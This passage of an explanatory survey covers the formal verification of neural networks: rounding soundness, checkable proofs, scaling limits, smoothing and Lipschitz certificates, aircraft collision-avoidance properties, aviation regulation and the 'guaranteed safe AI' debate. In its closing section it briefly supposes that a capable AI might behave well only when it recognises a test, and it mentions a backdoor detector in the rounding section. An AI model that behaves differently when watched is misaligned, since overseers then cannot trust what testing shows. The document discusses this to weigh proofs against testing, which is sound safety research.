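Outward rounding protects a proof against the verifier's own rounding errors. When a bound can't be represented exactly, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three decimal digits, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The bounds become slightly looser, but they always contain the exact value. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool on an ordinary processor, but not on graphics cards, which the fastest verifiers rely on.

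Bounds computed with outward rounding can also hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision as the network and adds the numbers in the same order. Szász and colleagues proved this for interval bounds. The operator then has to keep the hardware, libraries and batch size unchanged, and may have to give up some parallel computation. If a software update changes the order of a sum, the operator has to run the verifier again.

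They suggest that if the order is unknown, finding the one that gives the lowest result is probably NP-hard. They offer no practically sound verifier and expect that one would need strong assumptions about where the network runs.

A verifier could avoid that search by using a standard result from numerical analysis. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, rounding each step to the nearest representable number, the total error is at most

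(n − 1) · u · (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. For the detector with 512 ones this is about 1,026, so the verifier would get a range from −514 to 1,538. The range includes 0, and the verifier would no longer rule out the backdoor. The extra computation is modest, but the wider ranges add up from layer to layer. The formula also requires a known precision, and it doesn't cover libraries that compute convolutions by a different algorithm.

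Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction, which works because every floating-point number is a fraction. The fractions get longer with multiplication. Multiplying two numbers with 24 binary digits can give 48 digits, and multiplying ten can give 240, so an exact calculation through a deep network is slow. Exact arithmetic also removes only the verifier's rounding errors, because the deployed network still rounds.

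Whole-number arithmetic solves both problems where a network can use it, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order unless the total exceeds the available range. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks as a possible route to verification that is sound in practice. These networks use whole-number arithmetic and have a known limit on rounding errors.

### Proofs for another program to check

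A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. The user then doesn't have to trust the verifier's code or its arithmetic.

Branch and bound already produces a tree of cases in which each leaf is a set of linear constraints with no solution. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that multiplying some of the constraints in each set by suitable numbers and adding them gives a contradiction. The proof therefore only has to list the tree and the multipliers.

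In the example network at radius 1, a counterexample needs h1 + h2 to be at least 2.5. The proof has three leaves:

| Case | Constraints to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | h1 = 0, h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1, half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, twice x1 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |

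The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that no inequality has a negative multiplier, and that the sums are right. It must also confirm that z2 stays between −2 and 2, because the upper line for h2 depends on those bounds. It can use exact fractions for all of this, since it only adds and multiplies. If the verifier supplies a wrong multiplier, the sums don't produce a contradiction and the checker rejects the proof.

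Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs based on Farkas' lemma to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Verifiers based on bound propagation could similarly output the slopes α and multipliers β for each leaf. Any permitted values give a sound bound, so a checker could recompute the bound exactly without repeating the search for good values.

Proofs get longer as the trees get larger. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits to prove the "clear of conflict" property for 41 ACAS Xu networks. If each leaf stored four multipliers for each of the 300 ReLUs, at 8 bytes each, the proofs would take about 14 gigabytes, although leaving out the zeros could shrink them considerably. Storing only the neuron used for each split would take about 6 megabytes, at 4 bytes per split. The checker would then have to refute every leaf itself, which takes longer, and we would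 also have to trust any solver it used. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026), by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, uses trees of this kind as a common proof format for different verifiers.

Some verifiers replace a large network with a smaller one that encloses its behaviour. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides the proof for such a verifier into one part showing that the small network has the property being verified and another showing that the result carries over to the original.

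The competition does not yet require proofs for "unsat" answers, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Yang and colleagues have already obtained checked proofs for 124 of 125 problems on binarized networks. Even a checked proof covers only the network and property given to the checker, and it usually assumes exact arithmetic.

### A checklist for a reported proof

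- **Is it the right network?** Compare the verified file with the one that runs. If anyone converted, compressed or quantised the network afterwards, verify the new version.
- **Is it the right property?** Check that the original input satisfies the input conditions, and that the radius is on the network's input scale.
- **How large is the proven margin?** A lower bound of 0.3 leaves room for ordinary rounding errors, while a bound of 0.000001 may not. Many tools report only "unsat", so ask for the number.
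- **Do the scores match?** Run the deployed network and the verified file on the same few hundred inputs. If their scores differ by an amount close to the proven margin, the proof is of little use.
- **Which arithmetic did the verifier use?** Find out the precision, whether it rounds outward, and whether any of its "unsat" answers are only probabilistic.
- **Has this version of the tool passed tests with known answers?** A good result from an earlier version may not apply after the code changes.
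- **Does an independent tool agree?** α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both use the library auto_LiRPA, so one bug could affect both.
- **Has a separate program checked the proof?** If so, find out whether the checker read the original network file or a translation that the verifier produced.
- **Who supplied the network?** If the source is untrusted, test it on the actual hardware, at the actual precision, and with different batch sizes.

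## How large a network can be verified

A proof may concern a network far smaller than those in everyday use. The usual measure of scale is the number of parameters (weights and biases), but this is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But neither proved any of the 68 true properties in a benchmark on the stability of a small drone's controller, which has 275 parameters according to Ladner and colleagues.

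### What makes a property hard

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number of neurons, because stable neurons add no error and never need splitting. The number of unstable neurons depends on the input as well as the network. In the example network from the earlier sections, both neurons are unstable at (0, 0) for every radius. At (2, 0), where the network predicts B, both neurons stay positive for every radius below 1. B's score then exceeds A's by exactly 2·x1 − 2.5, so the linear bounds are exact, and a single pass proves robustness up to the true limit of 0.75.

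ReluSplitter, a competition benchmark, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. One simple way to do this uses an identity that holds for every z:

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

Suppose a neuron's input z ranges from 1 to 3, so the neuron is stable. Passing z through this identity first, with t = 2, adds two neurons whose inputs range from −1 to 1. The network's outputs stay the same, but the verifier now has to handle two unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances of this benchmark, while SuperSimple, which cannot split neurons, solved 52.

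A larger radius widens every neuron's input range and makes more neurons unstable, which is largely why Reluplex slowed down so much at larger radii. Errors can grow through more layers in a deeper network, and some activation functions are harder to enclose than a ReLU, as in the traffic-sign networks. Training can offset much of this difficulty.

The number of inputs can matter more than all of these. One benchmark has networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and five tools solved all 32 instances. One of the five was SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers are only guesses based on sampling. Its guesses always agreed with the other tools' proofs, probably because a two-dimensional square is easy to sample densely. The parameter count is also inflated, because the proposer stacked each network's parallel computation paths into one fully connected network, which filled the weight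 matrices with zeros.

### Solve rates by benchmark

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5%* |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| Two-input networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
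| Generated camera images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

*Without ACT, which reported 100%.

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the limit of 116 seconds per instance: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days.

The percentages for image classifiers depend heavily on which images the proposers kept. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out the images that plain CROWN could verify. The benchmark of networks with certified training is harder still by design. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each test image, then chose 18 of the 60 instances from those that had timed out. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances (63%), close to the 42 it had solved beforehand with more time.

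The VGG-16 properties in the table allow very different perturbations. Some let a single pixel change, which leaves at most three values free, and others let all 150,528 values change. Ladner and colleagues do not give the radii. The radii for whole-image changes are probably very small, because α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network that was not trained for robustness. The result shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but it provides little evidence about robustness to noticeable changes.

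### A perfect score on vision transformers

Apart from ACT's score, the lowest figure in the table is for some of the smallest networks. These are two vision transformers, with two and three layers, that classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Although the properties use a radius of only 1/255, α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the 200, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

ACT reported all 200 as verified, but its results elsewhere give reason for doubt. It proved 35 properties on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and 2 on a benchmark of fully connected image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 25. ACT would need some special strength with transformers to lead by 77 on them. It also received seven penalties on the sheared digits, all for properties that other tools had refuted. Until another tool or a proof checker confirms ACT's answers on the transformers, 123 is the safer figure.

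### Why transformers are hard

A transformer works on a list of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each as a vector. Its main operation, attention, computes three further vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant one token is to another, it multiplies the entries of the first token's query by those of the second token's key and adds up the products. Softmax turns a token's scores s1, …, sn into positive weights that sum to 1:

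weight i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s1) + … + e^(sn)).

The token's new vector is the weighted sum of all the values.

Attention repeatedly multiplies unknown quantities together, because its queries, keys, values and attention weights all depend on the input. A ReLU network's weighted sums only multiply unknowns by fixed weights, which zonotopes handle exactly. A product such as (1 + e1)·(1 + e2) contains the nonlinear term e1·e2, which a zonotope has to replace with a new generator. With 100 tokens, a single attention head computes 10,000 scores, each a sum of many such products.

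Softmax adds another source of error. Suppose a token has two scores, each between −1 and 1. Each weight can then be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, but the two always sum to 1. If the values they multiply both equal 10, the output is exactly 10. Box bounds treat the weights as independent, so they allow any output from 2.4 to 17.6.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) keeps the link between the weights by writing them all in terms of the same symbols, so that subtracting one from another accounts for their relationship. DeepT, a transformer verifier from 2021, already used zonotopes to handle softmax for sets of inputs, so the paper overstates its case when it says that the literature had no sound way to do this. Ordinary zonotopes are still imprecise here. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger,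 Urban and Wei, 2025) studies a richer shape that adds linear constraints and two-valued generators and can represent non-convex sets. Existing methods need a mixed-integer solver to compute its bounds, which takes exponential time, so the paper proposes Lagrangian duality instead.

Splitting is also less effective for softmax than for ReLUs. Fixing an unstable ReLU as active or inactive makes it exactly linear, but halving the range of a softmax score leaves two shorter curves that each still need approximating. Many transformers also contain layer normalisation, which adds another unknown denominator by dividing each vector by its own standard deviation. The competition's proposers replaced it with batch normalisation, whose divisor is fixed after training.

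### What has been verified for language models

The perturbation set is also difficult to handle for text. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, the sentence has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can enclose their embeddings in one shape, as the safeNLP benchmark does for reworded sentences. Inserting or deleting a word is harder to cover because it shifts the position of every later word.

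Early work on text used interval bounds for word substitutions. Casadio and colleagues write that zonotopes later gave tighter results. DeepT, which targets synonym substitution in transformers, certified larger radii than earlier methods and could handle much larger networks. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) used zonotopes to certify fairness properties, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied the zonotopes in the CORA toolbox to language models. The developers of NeuralSAT have proposed ZonoGPT (2026), described in its title as a step "towards" an abstract domain for large GPT models.

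*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for two pretrained language models: BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters and classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. For GPT-2, the property to be verified is that slight changes to the embeddings don't change the most likely next token. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, too many to bound together, so the method builds its zonotope for a smaller group of them.

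These results are not proofs, because the method relies on a safety multiplier whose size the researchers chose by experiment. A multiplier of 1.5 produced some unsound results, while 2.0 produced none in 450 tests. Those tests used only 150 different samples, so the true failure rate per sample could still be as high as about 2%. The larger multiplier also lowered the main certification rate, at a radius of 0.002, from 54% to 40%.

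The radius is so small that the region almost certainly contains no other word, since entries in GPT-2's word embeddings are typically around 0.1 in size. The property also covers only one token, so a guarantee for a 100-token answer would need 100 such results, one after another.

GPT-2 is small by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. It is more than ten million times as large as the vision transformers in the competition, for which verifiers do aim at real proofs.

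### Randomized smoothing

Two other approaches avoid analysing the network neuron by neuron and can handle much larger networks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes them as the leading methods for L2 perturbations.

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that takes a vote. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If p is above one half, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

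R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16.

The formula is easiest to understand when the classifier's boundary is straight. If the image lies at distance d from the boundary, the noisy image stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), and solving for d gives the formula, d = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight boundary is the worst case, so every other classifier with the same p is at least as robust after smoothing.

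Nothing in the formula refers to the network's size, depth or activation functions. The classifier can be a black box, but the guarantee is weaker than a verifier's in several ways:

- It applies to the vote. The original classifier may still have counterexamples close to the image.
- It is statistical. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples, with a small chance of error such as 0.1% per image.
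- It takes a lot of computation, often thousands of runs for each image.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same class, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9993, so the radius is 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ = 0.25. In the MNIST results of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), standard smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies 69% of images at a radius of 0.75 and none at a radius of 1. With σ = 0.5, it certifies 70.6% at a radius of 1. More noise permits larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate on harder images.

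A denoiser reduces this loss. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on their set-up, using a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. Its method had the best clean accuracy of those compared. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

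An L2 radius of 0.5 or 1 allows a visible change to a few pixels but only a tiny change to all of them. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388, so a radius of 1 allows every value to change by 1/388 at once. That is about two-thirds of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L·d. If a network's classification margins all have constant L and the smallest margin at an image is m, the network is robust at that image for every radius below m/L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, points out that once L is known, certifying an image takes a single run of the network.

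It is hard to find an L small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of all the layers is simple, but it usually gives a number that is far too large. Suppose one layer keeps its first input and divides the second by ten, and the next layer divides the first by ten and keeps the second. Each layer has constant 1, so the product is 1, but together they divide both inputs by ten, so the true constant is 0.1. The certified radius computed from the product is therefore a tenth of what the true constant would give.

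Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this because they preserve length in every direction. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that such constraints make the product a meaningful bound, with limited extra training time. The example network has this structure, since its first weight matrix is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2. The two output weights of 1 add another factor of √2, so the product is 2. At (0, 0), class A leads by 2.5, and dividing by 2 gives a certified L2 radius of 1.25. The nearest counterexample, (1.25, 0), is at that distance, so this simple bound is exact here.

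In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to ImageNet networks with one to two billion parameters. They update the weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, replace convolutions with shifts of the image's features, and use an activation function based on the absolute value, which preserves the norm of its input. At an L2 radius of 1, the networks' certified accuracy on ImageNet was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

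Unlike smoothing, this gives a deterministic guarantee for the network itself. But it only works for networks trained this way from the start, and standard attention does not fit the design. *Lipschitz Thinking* states that networks built from standard layers have a Lipschitz constant, with attention as the exception. The product of queries and keys changes faster when the vectors are larger, so no single constant covers all inputs.

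### The dispute over scaling

Sceptics can point to the transformer results, where at 1/255 the best confirmed tool leaves 77 of 200 properties undecided on networks with about 70,000 parameters. Exact verification is also NP-complete, so faster machines may not help much. If each further unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, a verifier with a thousand times as many GPUs can split only about ten more neurons in the same time. Certified training also becomes less effective on larger problems, as the results on downscaled ImageNet images showed.

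The argument that larger networks can be verified rests partly on hardware and software. Memory is often the immediate limit. A table of linear bounds that expresses 100,000 neurons in terms of 100,000 others has ten billion entries, or 40 GB at four bytes each, while the GPU most tools used in the 2026 competition had 24 GB. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques for training large models to α,β-CROWN. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several GPUs that compute their parts simultaneously. Fully sharded data parallelism stores a piece of each matrix on every GPU and assembles a layer only when needed. With better software, Singh and colleagues also reduced peak GPU memory by a factor of 2.6 compared with the system on which they built Scepter.

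These advances let an analysis finish on a larger network, but they don't tighten its bounds. Compositional proofs might help with both problems by splitting the proof into two smaller ones. The verifier picks a layer and a condition on its values, then proves that every input in the perturbation set produces values that meet the condition, and that every set of values meeting it leads to the right class. For the example network at radius 1, the condition h1 + h2 ≤ 2 works because it guarantees a margin of at least 0.5. The condition that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2 is also true, but it allows a sum of 4, so the second proof fails. A useful condition has to be simple enough to handle and tight enough to prove the property, and finding one for a layer with thousands of neurons may be as hard as the original problem.

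The optimists' strongest argument is that networks can be trained to be verifiable. LipNeXt is at least seven times larger than VGG-16, yet certifying its outputs takes almost no computation because its design keeps the bound tight. Size alone therefore does not prevent certification when a network is built for it, at least for L2 changes to images. The sceptics have a much stronger case on networks already trained for other purposes, which include nearly all large language models. GPT-2 and BERT-tiny are both such networks, so their results do not show how much training for verifiability could achieve with text.

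## What a robustness proof contributes to the safety of a system

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier reads 1,000 road photographs correctly, and a verifier proves that it is locally robust at every one of them. Even if the photographs are a random sample of what a car's camera will see, this result shows only, with 95% confidence, that the network is correct and robust on at least 99.7% of images. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, and the network could be wrong or not robust on 0.3% of them, or 108 images.

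Running the verifier on every new image while the car drives would not show that the network's decisions are correct, because nobody has labelled those images. If snow covers a stop sign and the network reads it as a speed limit, that wrong decision may well be robust. The proof does rule out one cause of failure, which is sensor noise within the perturbation set changing the decision.

Engineers combine such results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To use a robustness proof there, they need other evidence too:

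| What must also be true | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Disturbances in service stay within the perturbation set | measurements of the sensors and surroundings |
| The network is right about the undisturbed input | tests on labelled data |
| The network that runs is the one the verifier analysed | control of files, software and hardware |
| Correct decisions lead to safe behaviour | analysis of the whole system |
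| Someone or something notices unfamiliar conditions | monitoring during operation |

### Two ACAS Xu properties

The ACAS Xu networks advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. They approximate a table of advisories of about 2 GB. The system chooses one of 45 networks according to the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The chosen network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and both speeds, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

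Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, two of them are:

- **Property 3:** if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
- **Property 5:** if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

They proved property 3 for 42 networks and property 5 for the one network they tested it on. Both properties are stronger than local robustness because they cover a whole region of encounters instead of the surroundings of sampled inputs, and because they specify which advisories are acceptable.

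The regions are much narrower than the wording suggests, however. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more and closing at over 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, a turn at that point comes too late, and safety depends on advisories given many seconds earlier, which the property doesn't cover. Property 5 covers distances from 250 to 400 feet. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so aircraft in this region have already broken the horizontal limit.

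*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes all ten properties as proved, although Katz and colleagues refuted some of them. It also points out a larger gap: no one has used formal methods to show that the networks follow the intended policy across a complete grid of inputs.

Failed proofs can be more useful to a safety engineer than successful ones. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes using the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou found that the ownship always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

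### Closing the loop

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. Closed-loop verification accounts for that movement by combining the network with equations that describe the system it steers. It then determines where the system can go from a given set of starting states. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish "avoid" properties, which require that no possible trajectory enters an unsafe state, from "reach" properties, which require every trajectory to arrive at a goal.

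A tool computes an enclosure of the network's possible commands, uses the equations of motion to enclose the next states, and feeds that enclosure back into the network. Errors therefore compound over time as well as across layers. If each step makes the enclosure 5% too wide, it is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps. Tools that analyse the network and the motion separately also discard the link between each command and its state. Akinwande and colleagues instead join all the time steps into one graph, so that bound propagation keeps these links, and use branch and bound to refine the equations of motion as well as to split neurons.

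The ARCH workshop runs an annual comparison of closed-loop tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. In one, a network controls a car's speed, and the car in front suddenly slows down. All four tools proved, in about three seconds or less, that the car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots on climbing and descending. It uses nine networks, each with 100 hidden neurons. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. With up to three choices a second, there can be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, so the tools were allowed to assume a fixed strategy for choosing the acceleration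 instead.

| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always takes the middle choice | Pilot always takes the choice that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

The tools that attempted each case agreed, but a "verified" result for the "closest" strategy doesn't establish the original property, which covers every choice. That strategy isn't necessarily the worst, because the choice that brings the aircraft closest now also affects the next advisory.

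We can learn little about the networks from the two falsified rows, because no network could have passed. The strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even at that acceleration, an ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and is descending at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds.

The check also covers only the first ten seconds of the encounter, which begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A falsified run is therefore not yet a near mid-air collision, and a verified run does not cover the 15 seconds before the aircraft are closest.

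The choice of model can reverse a verification result. Three tools modeled a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the controller keeps a pendulum within its limits. The fourth, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found a violation. The results apply to different systems, so a safety case has to establish which one matches the hardware.

No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. A spacecraft-docking problem remains open. Its controller appears safe in simulations, but JuliaReach could prove it safe only for half the original range of initial velocities.

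Training a controller on whole sets of states can also make it faster to verify. For a robot that must steer around an obstacle, CORA verified a controller trained this way in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary controller.

When a full proof is infeasible, engineers can add a simpler safeguard outside the network. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and switches to a backup planner if the network's plan looks unsafe. The researchers tried it with a deliberately defective network. With this design, the safety case depends mainly on the monitor and the backup planner, which conventional methods can check.

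### What regulators and standards bodies accept

Aviation has gone furthest in working out where formal proofs might fit, but its vocabulary differs from that of verification research. In the draft standard that Cofer outlines, "stability" is close to what verification researchers call local robustness, while "robustness" means behaviour near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which a system is designed.

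The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA) in April 2023. Their example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of bearings in airborne equipment. According to Cofer, they checked its stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. For example, signs of greater wear should never lengthen the predicted life. Mechanics use the estimates for maintenance on the ground, so an error is less immediately dangerous than one in a flight controller.

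Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) write that certification and standards bodies are advocating formal methods as a means of compliance, the evidence an applicant offers to show that a requirement is met. ForMuLA is more cautious. It identifies some formal methods as efficient ways to meet certain objectives, according to EASA, but it recommends no specific method or tool and concludes that the tools need to scale better.

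Outside aviation, the main document is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), an international standard on selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Several later documents are still drafts. EASA (2026) gives the dates of its own publications and of the EU's AI Act, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives the target date for the industry standard ED-324.

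| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| ForMuLA (April 2023) | research report | no |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | published standard | no, voluntary |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | published guidance | no |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (November 2025) | proposed specifications | no |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 3 (June 2026) | proposal | no |
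| ED-324, on machine learning in aircraft systems | draft, due 31 December 2026 | no |
| EU AI Act | in force since August 2024, with duties phased in | yes |

The AI Act, the only binding document in the table, requires high-risk systems to be suitably robust but does not require a formal proof. The 2025 proposal is EASA's response to the Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as planning a second proposal to link the new framework to existing aviation regulations.

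EASA treats proofs as one kind of evidence among several in its guidance. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, it asks applicants to design systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the operational design domain and whether their outputs and confidence stay within set limits. It also asks applicants to record enough data to explain the system's behaviour after an accident.

Cofer suggests starting with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, and thinks these could be approved even for the most critical functions. Complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet the same objectives. This matches the verification results, in which tools settle every ACAS Xu benchmark but leave many image properties undecided.

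### Could proofs make advanced AI safe?

Some researchers want formal proofs to play a much larger part. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a safety case for advanced AI have three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Its co-authors include Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, who led the first paper on adversarial examples.

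Proponents of such proofs argue that testing is weak evidence of safety, because a capable system will meet situations that no tester thought of and might behave well only when it recognises a test. A proof covers every situation in the world model. It also doesn't require analysing a huge network, since the AI could propose a plan or a small controller together with a proof that it is safe, and a simple program could check the proof before anyone acts on the plan. The world model can include uncertainty, in which case the guarantee is an upper limit on the probability of harm.

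Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, whereas the harms that matter happen in the physical world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does in the human body, and no existing model is nearly detailed enough. Someone would also have to measure the starting conditions precisely and keep inspecting the hardware to confirm that it still matches the proof.

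Proponents can reply that engineers already trust approximate models of bridges and aircraft because they add safety margins, and that a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when observations depart from the model. This reply is strongest where the physics is well understood and weaker for an AI that acts on people and institutions. Nobody knows how large the margin should be for such an AI, and a system that searches hard for effective plans may find ones that exploit errors in the model.

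Dickson also doubted that AI would improve formal verification soon enough to help. He has turned out to be wrong about finding proofs and writing verifiers. The verifier Vibecheck was built with a coding agent, and AI found the 3-SAT algorithm. But his main concern is the missing models and measurements, which faster proofs don't supply.

Robustness verification supports the proponents' case because it has produced proofs that cover far more inputs than anyone could test, and separate programs can check some of those proofs. A proof about a plan doesn't require a proof about the network that wrote it, so the difficulties of verifying large language models count less against the proposal than they might seem to.

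Local robustness is unusually easy to specify, however, because it needs no world model or definition of harm. Closed-loop verification tests the proposal better because it has all three components, and the evidence there favours Dickson. Although the controllers are tiny and the equations of motion are known, the VerticalCAS specification stops before the aircraft are closest and includes cases that no controller could pass. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of that specification without revealing either problem.
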